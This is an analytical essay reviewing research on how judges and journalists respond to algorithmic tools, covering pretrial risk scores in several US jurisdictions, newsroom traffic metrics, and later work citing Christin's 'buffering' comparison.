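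Part of the reason was that judges weighed youth differently from the tool. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points and their sentences grew by 12 percent, relative to older defendants. Had judges followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent. Whether judges were wrong to depart from the scores depends on what a sentence is for. If the only aim is to prevent crime, they ignored useful information, but a judge may also be lenient because a 19-year-old is less to blame, which a risk score doesn't measure.

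Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did increase in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the published version (2024), Stevenson and Doleac also conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but systematically departed from it, with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

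It is fair to say that judges in Pennsylvania ignored the risk scores, but not that judges in Kentucky and Virginia did. The design of the tools may explain much of the difference. In Kentucky, officers told the judge the risk category by telephone, and the law recommended a particular decision. Pennsylvania's judges had to find an ambiguous box on a form, and the box concerned a report that many of them did not want.

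### How far judges follow scores now

Surveys give a more favorable picture. In a 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan, 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with pretrial risk assessments, and 63 percent said they always or often agreed with the scores. But consistency is weak evidence of influence, because a judge who would have released a defendant anyway makes a decision consistent with a low score whether or not she has read it.

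Esthappan's own interviews, from 2022 and 2023, suggest that judges used scores more strategically, citing them selectively to justify punitive decisions when under pressure from heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties, or public scrutiny. This resembles how the crime reporters brought up traffic figures when the figures helped their case. It also complicates the idea of buffering, because these judges at least sometimes protected their discretion by using the score.

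More recent studies of court outcomes have found modest or temporary effects. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, examined Travis County, Texas, where risk assessment began overnight, which let them compare defendants from just before and just after the change. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Kentucky's effect also faded, over several years, and Virginia's judges gradually relied less on their scores. The decline in all three states is probably not a coincidence. Judges may try a new tool while officials are promoting it and then return to their old habits, in which case an evaluation from the first few months will overstate the tool's lasting effect.

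Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in a randomized trial, the strongest design for measuring its effect. The assessment uses nine factors to estimate whether a defendant will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners had access to it in half of initial appearances but not in the other half, and they were free to depart from it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Preliminary data had pointed to little overall effect on the commissioners' decisions. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a year-to-year comparison. The Virginia findings are still a reason for caution, because an average effect near zero can also arise when officials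 become harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others.

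## What the comparison explains, and how it has been used

### Whom the number judges, and who pays

An audience metric measures the journalist's own work. A story that draws few readers counts against its writer, and an editor can add up a month of such figures to evaluate that person. A risk score describes the defendant, so a judge learns nothing about her own performance from it, although an election opponent might later use a high score to attack her for releasing him.

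People in newsrooms and courts therefore had different reasons for avoiding the numbers. The writer who told Christin that traffic figures were stressful was avoiding a judgment of their own articles. The former prosecutor who spoke to her objected to the quality of the evidence, and Stanford News reported the remark that "the output is only as good as the input". Christin uses the term "buffering" for both reactions, which makes the two professions look somewhat more alike than they were.

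The promoters of the tools also had different powers. In newsrooms, they were owners and managers, who wanted traffic and employed the journalists. In courts, they were mostly legislators, sentencing commissions and reformers, few of whom could dismiss a judge. Many of them hoped to reduce racial bias.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on workplace algorithms, includes a case that suggests that protection matters a great deal. Salespeople at a telecommunications company had software that recommended which customers to approach. They worked on commission, often disagreed with the recommendations and could not see what they were based on. They complied only for show, and the company eventually fired many of them. The judges and prosecutors in Christin's 2017 article also complained that their tools were unintelligible, but a judge who disregards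 a score normally keeps her job. Journalists are somewhere in between. A well-known writer can dismiss traffic figures as commercial, while a reporter on an unpopular beat may lose it.

A journalist who ignores the metrics may lose the publisher revenue and face consequences later, but when a judge ignores a risk score, the consequences fall on other people. A defendant may stay in jail despite a low score, or a high-risk defendant may go free and hurt someone. Ignoring the score can also help a defendant, because some tools recommend harsher treatment than judges would choose themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithmic advice to judges, cite an analysis of the Public Safety Assessment which found that following the tool's recommendations would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often compared with human decisions.

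They also describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The more successful judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the less successful ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. Overriding a score is therefore neither good nor bad in general, and counting how many judges do it doesn't show whether defendants are better off.

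### Three conditions for resistance

In 2015 Christin named three conditions that affect how much professionals resist an algorithm: how the algorithm is built, whether the profession has a monopoly on its expertise, and whether a central authority pushes the tool. Later evidence supports some of these conditions more than others.

Construction explains little if it means complexity. Most risk tools are simple statistical models, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and even the commercial tool COMPAS seems to work roughly like a weighted checklist. Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored a simple points-based tool, while Kentucky's judges responded to one. Pageviews are easy to understand, yet some writers avoided them. Construction explains more if it includes how results are presented, because the presentation was much clearer in Kentucky than in Pennsylvania.

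The monopoly condition is more useful for explaining who can resist the numbers than who will. Judges should find it easier than journalists to disregard them, because only a judge can sentence a defendant, while anyone can publish an article. But judges in Kentucky and Pennsylvania had the same monopoly and behaved differently. Within journalism, where nobody has a monopoly, prestige seems to offer some of the same protection. Christin later wrote that a news organization's standing affects how well its journalists can protect their editorial ambitions from traffic figures.

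Central authority is the best-supported explanation. Brayne and Christin found that police departments, which are highly hierarchical, imposed predictive software more strictly than courts, which are more fragmented, especially where judges are elected. Kentucky also fits, since leniency rose after its legislature ordered the use of a tool in 2011. But an order alone is not enough, since some Pennsylvania judges did not know about the tool their legislature had ordered.

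The comparison between police officers and legal professionals cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of how well people thought they understood the tools, because the two groups differed in both. Police officers did not find their software particularly opaque, while legal professionals often found risk scores mysterious.

Pressure from above can also provoke resistance, as it did at the Paris newsroom LaPlace when managers proposed individual goals. A central authority may reduce foot-dragging while giving people something definite to criticize. Christin's condition would be more precise if it separated how much people use a tool from how much they object to it, because a manager's order can increase both.

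### Where discretion goes

Brayne and Christin argued that predictive tools move discretion to parts of an organization where it is less visible and less accountable, rather than replacing it. Christin's example was the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which shifted power from judges to prosecutors.

Before the federal sentencing guidelines, judges based sentences largely on the individual case. In 1987, according to *Datafication of Law*, the guidelines imposed uniform protocols for sentencing. The recommended sentence now depended heavily on the offense and the defendant's criminal record. A judge could not change the record, but a prosecutor could influence the recommended sentence by choosing what to charge and offering to drop a charge in return for a guilty plea.

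Suppose the same facts could support either of two charges, and the guidelines recommend about two years for one and about five for the other. Before the guidelines, a judge would have chosen between two and five years in open court. Under mandatory guidelines, the judge chooses within a narrow range set by the prosecutor's charge. The three-year difference then depends on discretion exercised in an office or a plea negotiation, where no one has to give reasons in public. The Supreme Court's 2005 *Booker* decision gave judges back some of their discretion by making the guidelines advisory.

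Risk scores depend on similar choices by people whom the defendant may never meet. A pretrial officer decides whether an address counts as settled. A commission decides where "high risk" begins, and the judge sees only the resulting label. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that statistics cannot determine whether a 20 percent chance of reoffending should count as high risk. With a lower threshold, the label covers more of the people who would reoffend, but also more of those who would not.

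Kellogg and colleagues describe an example from another study. A police organization that introduced predictive software created the job of intelligence officer to bring police work into line with the software's output. The intelligence officers instead steered the police according to their own, largely subjective, interpretations. Discretion had passed to a new group of people, and an outsider could easily have mistaken their opinions for the software's output.

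The Sentencing Guidelines are an imperfect model for risk scores, however. Until 2005 they were mandatory, so a judge could not disregard the range that a charge produced. Most risk scores are advisory, and if the judge never reads the score, the officer who filled in the form has gained no power over the decision. Christin's two main ideas therefore limit each other, because the more judges buffer themselves from a score, the less discretion it can move elsewhere. This displacement of discretion is a bigger concern in a place like Kentucky, where the risk category affected decisions, than in Pennsylvania, where it mostly did not.

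### Why agreement and self-report settle little

It is hard to tell from a judge's decisions whether she has used a score. In an invented example, a tool recommends release in 70 of 100 cases, and a judge who never looks at it also releases 70 defendants. If her decisions have no connection to the tool's recommendations, she will release about 49 of the 70 defendants recommended for release and detain about 9 of the other 30, so her decisions will match the recommendations in about 58 cases by chance.

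If researchers find that the judge and the tool agree in 70 of the 100 cases, the judge may have followed the tool in about 29 randomly chosen cases and ignored it in the other 71, where they agreed 41 times by chance. She may also never have opened the tool. Judges' decisions and tools' scores both depend on charges and criminal records, so they would agree more often than chance even if neither influenced the other.

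In a randomized trial in Dane County, officials who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of officials deciding without it. The trial covered 1,891 cases, which the reviewers consider a reasonable size. Officials may have changed some decisions without becoming more accurate, but someone who saw only the 70 percent figure would infer far more influence than the comparison supports.

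Asking the judges does not solve the problem, because people often describe their own decisions inaccurately. In a 1975 study that the same review cites, judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, such as employment and local ties, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In trademark cases, federal courts claimed to apply tests with as many as thirteen factors but appeared to use two. Christin's interviewees may still have been right that they ignored risk scores, but these findings suggest that even a sincere denial is weak evidence.

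The bail study also suggests how a score could influence a judge who never reads it. If a prosecutor sees a low score and asks for lower bail, and the judge follows the prosecutor, the score has affected the outcome even though the judge could truthfully say she did not use it. Crime reporters were in a similar position when they ignored traffic figures but wrote stories their editors had chosen with those figures in mind.

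The small number of sites also limits the findings. If judges ignored the scores in exactly half of American courts, a researcher who picked three courts at random would still have a one-in-eight chance of picking three where judges ignored them. Christin did not choose hers at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Research using other methods has nevertheless reached similar conclusions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find little sign that judges rely on it too much. One analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found lower incarceration after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Christin's general impression that the scores have limited influence has held up fairly well, but the stronger claim that professionals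 keep them out of their work altogether has not.

### What later researchers took from the article

Christin later turned the comparison into a research method. Her 2020 paper *The ethnographer and the algorithm* cites the 2017 article as an example of "algorithmic comparison", one of three strategies for studying systems whose code researchers cannot read. The second, "refraction", is to watch what changes when software enters a workplace, since people's reactions can reveal priorities and conflicts that were already there. The third, "triangulation", is to use algorithms to help with fieldwork, for example by entering key terms into a platform to find contrasting cases.

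Christin's example supports only part of her claim that comparison can help us understand secret algorithms. By comparing police software with court risk scores, she and Brayne learned that the police tools gather data continuously, while the court tools sort defendants into categories. They also learned which tools their users found opaque. These findings are useful, but such a comparison would not reveal how many points a secret formula gives for age, or whether the formula makes more mistakes about Black defendants. Answering those questions requires the code or an analysis of many scores and outcomes.

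*Algorithms at Work* took less from the article. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed research on how employers use algorithms to control workers and identified six mechanisms, including recommending, rating and replacing. They cite the 2017 article under recommending, for judges' and prosecutors' resentment of unintelligible risk tools. They discuss newsroom metrics separately, under rating, and cite Christin's later newsroom study there. They don't pair the two cases as Christin did, which is probably reasonable because the metric evaluates the worker and the risk score does not.

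The review's general theory suits newsrooms better than courts. It assumes that employers introduce technology to get more value from labor and that workers resist to protect their autonomy. This fits a publisher who sets traffic goals, but it is not obvious that a state gives judges risk scores to get more work out of them.

The review also describes workers who have much less room for buffering. Ride-hailing platforms could automatically remove drivers whose ratings fell below a certain level, and drivers often had no manager to appeal to. Drivers cannot resist these ratings by foot-dragging, because the ratings take effect without any action on their part. Kellogg and colleagues therefore include collective organizing and legal action among the forms of resistance they call "algoactivism".

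Carillon's *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box* (2025) cites the 2017 article and the 2020 method paper as guides to studying algorithms through fieldwork. He spent one or two days a week for thirteen months at RTBF, Belgium's French-speaking public broadcaster, while its data department developed software to recommend news articles. Editors were skeptical from the start, and they and the data department compromised by putting the recommendations at the bottom of the homepage, where few people would see them. The editors then gradually withdrew from the project, some because they opposed it and others because they lacked time or did not feel entitled to take part.

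The software soon made mistakes that editors might have anticipated. It recommended an article about the launch of the government's COVID-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. Later, it recommended articles on employee well-being and workplace abuse beside reports about a journalist who had died by suicide at the broadcaster's headquarters. Staff temporarily switched it off. Editors then raised their concerns in a new committee. The data team added rules to exclude sensitive topics, along with a way to mark articles as unsuitable for recommendation.

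Carillon found that by withdrawing, the editors had left the data team with more control over which stories readers saw. The 2017 comparison does not make this drawback of foot-dragging clear. A writer may keep her independence by ignoring a finished dashboard, but an editor who avoids meetings about an unfinished system lets other people decide how it will work.

The article's influence is harder to trace in research on fairness and human oversight. Esthappan and Ben-Menachem both discussed decoupling, but legal writers became interested in how judges use scores through other research. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that less biased scores may not produce less biased decisions, but it takes the point from Stevenson and Doleac's statistical study of Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also treat a tool's accuracy and its effect on judges as separate questions,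 and the research they describe on judges consists of experiments and analyses of court data, with no ethnography. Christin asked early on how courts used the scores, but much of the evidence that now shapes the legal debate came from economists and statisticians.
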